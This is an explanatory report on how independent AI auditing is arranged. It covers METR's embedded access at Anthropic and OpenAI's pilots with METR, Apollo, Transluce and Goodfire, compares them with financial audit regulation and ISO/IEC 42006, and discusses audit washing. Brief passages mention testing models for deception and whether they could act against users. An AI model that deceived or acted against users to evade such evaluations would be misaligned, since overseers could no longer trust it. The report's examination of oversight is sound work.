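The largest recent test of independence in AI auditing began in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

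Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but one of the other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

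Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the announcement. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

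The ties mainly affect METR's independence in appearance and do not show that its judgements are biased. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, so the comparison with banking overstates the authority that auditors have under a voluntary arrangement.

There is some evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had read the private version of the report. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. But Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it.

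### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

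The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will see at least one of them. A public report could therefore be accurate and still leave out the model that would worry readers most. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

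Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer described a failed safeguard that left no record, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them, though Apollo could report the refusal.

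In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models could act against users.

Goodfire's role is closest to an adviser's. It will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but Goodfire would face a self-review threat if it later assessed a model it had helped debug.

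OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Who selects, pays, grants access and controls publication

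The table compares these arrangements with others, including a pool of auditors like the one in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Selects the auditor | Pays | Grants access | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a listed company | Shareholders | The company | The law | The law requires publication |
| Ordinary private AI audit | The developer | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer |
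| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR should not depend on Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, with narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, except for computing | OpenAI | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| National audit office | The law | Taxpayers | The law | The audit office |
| Pool of assigned auditors | A regulator | Developers, through a levy | The law | The regulator or the auditor |

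The embedded assessors have made much progress on the problem of payment and some on publication, but developers still choose them and decide what they see. A pool of auditors assigned by the regulator would change that, but it would need enough competent auditors, and developers would have to let people they had not chosen near their most valuable secrets. Until a law creates such a pool, the most useful protection may be a duty to publish every refusal of access, which would take little effort.

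### Regulators that inspect audit firms

Financial auditors also have inspectors. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 US public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the share found to have serious faults is a poor estimate of the share among all audits. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

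ACCA, a professional body for accountants, regularly finds breaches of auditor independence when it reviews firms' work. Sometimes another auditor finds them first. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes a case in which a new auditor took over a client and discovered its predecessor's breaches. The regulator set fines of £1.25 million for the old firm and £70,000 for its partner, then cut both by about 45% for cooperation and early settlement. A developer that never changes the auditor of its AI systems loses the check that a successor provides.

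The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, requires firms to evaluate their own quality systems every year and report the results to the PCAOB. The PCAOB has postponed the standard by a year, to 15 December 2026, and proposed cutting parts of it. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the proposal would remove a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality systems. A firm that had failed to test an update to its AI tool would be less likely to hear about the failure from an outsider.

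In the UK, the FRC planned a review later in 2026 of how the eight largest audit firms use generative AI, according to DataSnipper, which sells audit software. The review could test whether the firms describe their AI tools accurately.

### Accreditation of AI certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the competence of their staff and how they plan and carry out audits. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, can assess certifiers against the standard and observe them at work.

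ISO/IEC 42006 builds on a general standard that forbids certifiers from selling advice on management systems. A certifier that has done a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the same system. These rules directly address the self-review threat. They do less about self-interest, because clients still choose and pay their certifiers and can switch to more lenient ones.

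Accreditation is also usually voluntary, so a company can display a certificate from a body that nobody has assessed. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI undergo no equivalent inspection. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which helps readers judge the assessment but does not subject it to inspection.

### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that audits without clear standards can give false assurance and hide harmful practices.

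Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and a strict audit and a weak audit each clear 95% of the safe ones. The strict audit clears 20% of the unsafe systems, so 60 of the 725 systems it clears (8%) are unsafe. The weak audit clears 90% of the unsafe systems, so 270 of the 935 systems it clears (29%) are unsafe, almost the same share as before the audit. A customer who mistakes the weak audit for a strict one will greatly underestimate the risk.

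In 2021 the hiring software company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. But the audit covered less than this suggested. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that it had examined only one use of the software, for candidates early in their careers.

The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that audits can hide a problem on a large scale, but it did not involve AI. New York's experience with hiring tools shows that a legal duty to publish audits is not enough if the enforcement agency misses most of their potential faults. There is little direct evidence on how often AI audits lead customers or regulators to trust an unsafe system.

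Defenders of imperfect audits reply that a published report gives critics something to challenge. Gerchick and colleagues could show how missing data might change the results of New York's bias audits only because employers had published the figures. METR (2026) published its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated review that accounted for planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic revised the report.

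The reply is convincing for audits like these, but a company that announces only that its system "passed" gives critics nothing to check. Engler could challenge HireVue's claim because the audit report stated its scope. A weak audit is more likely to do good than harm if the report also states the methods, the limits on the auditors' access and who paid for the audit, and if it stays online after a newer report replaces it.
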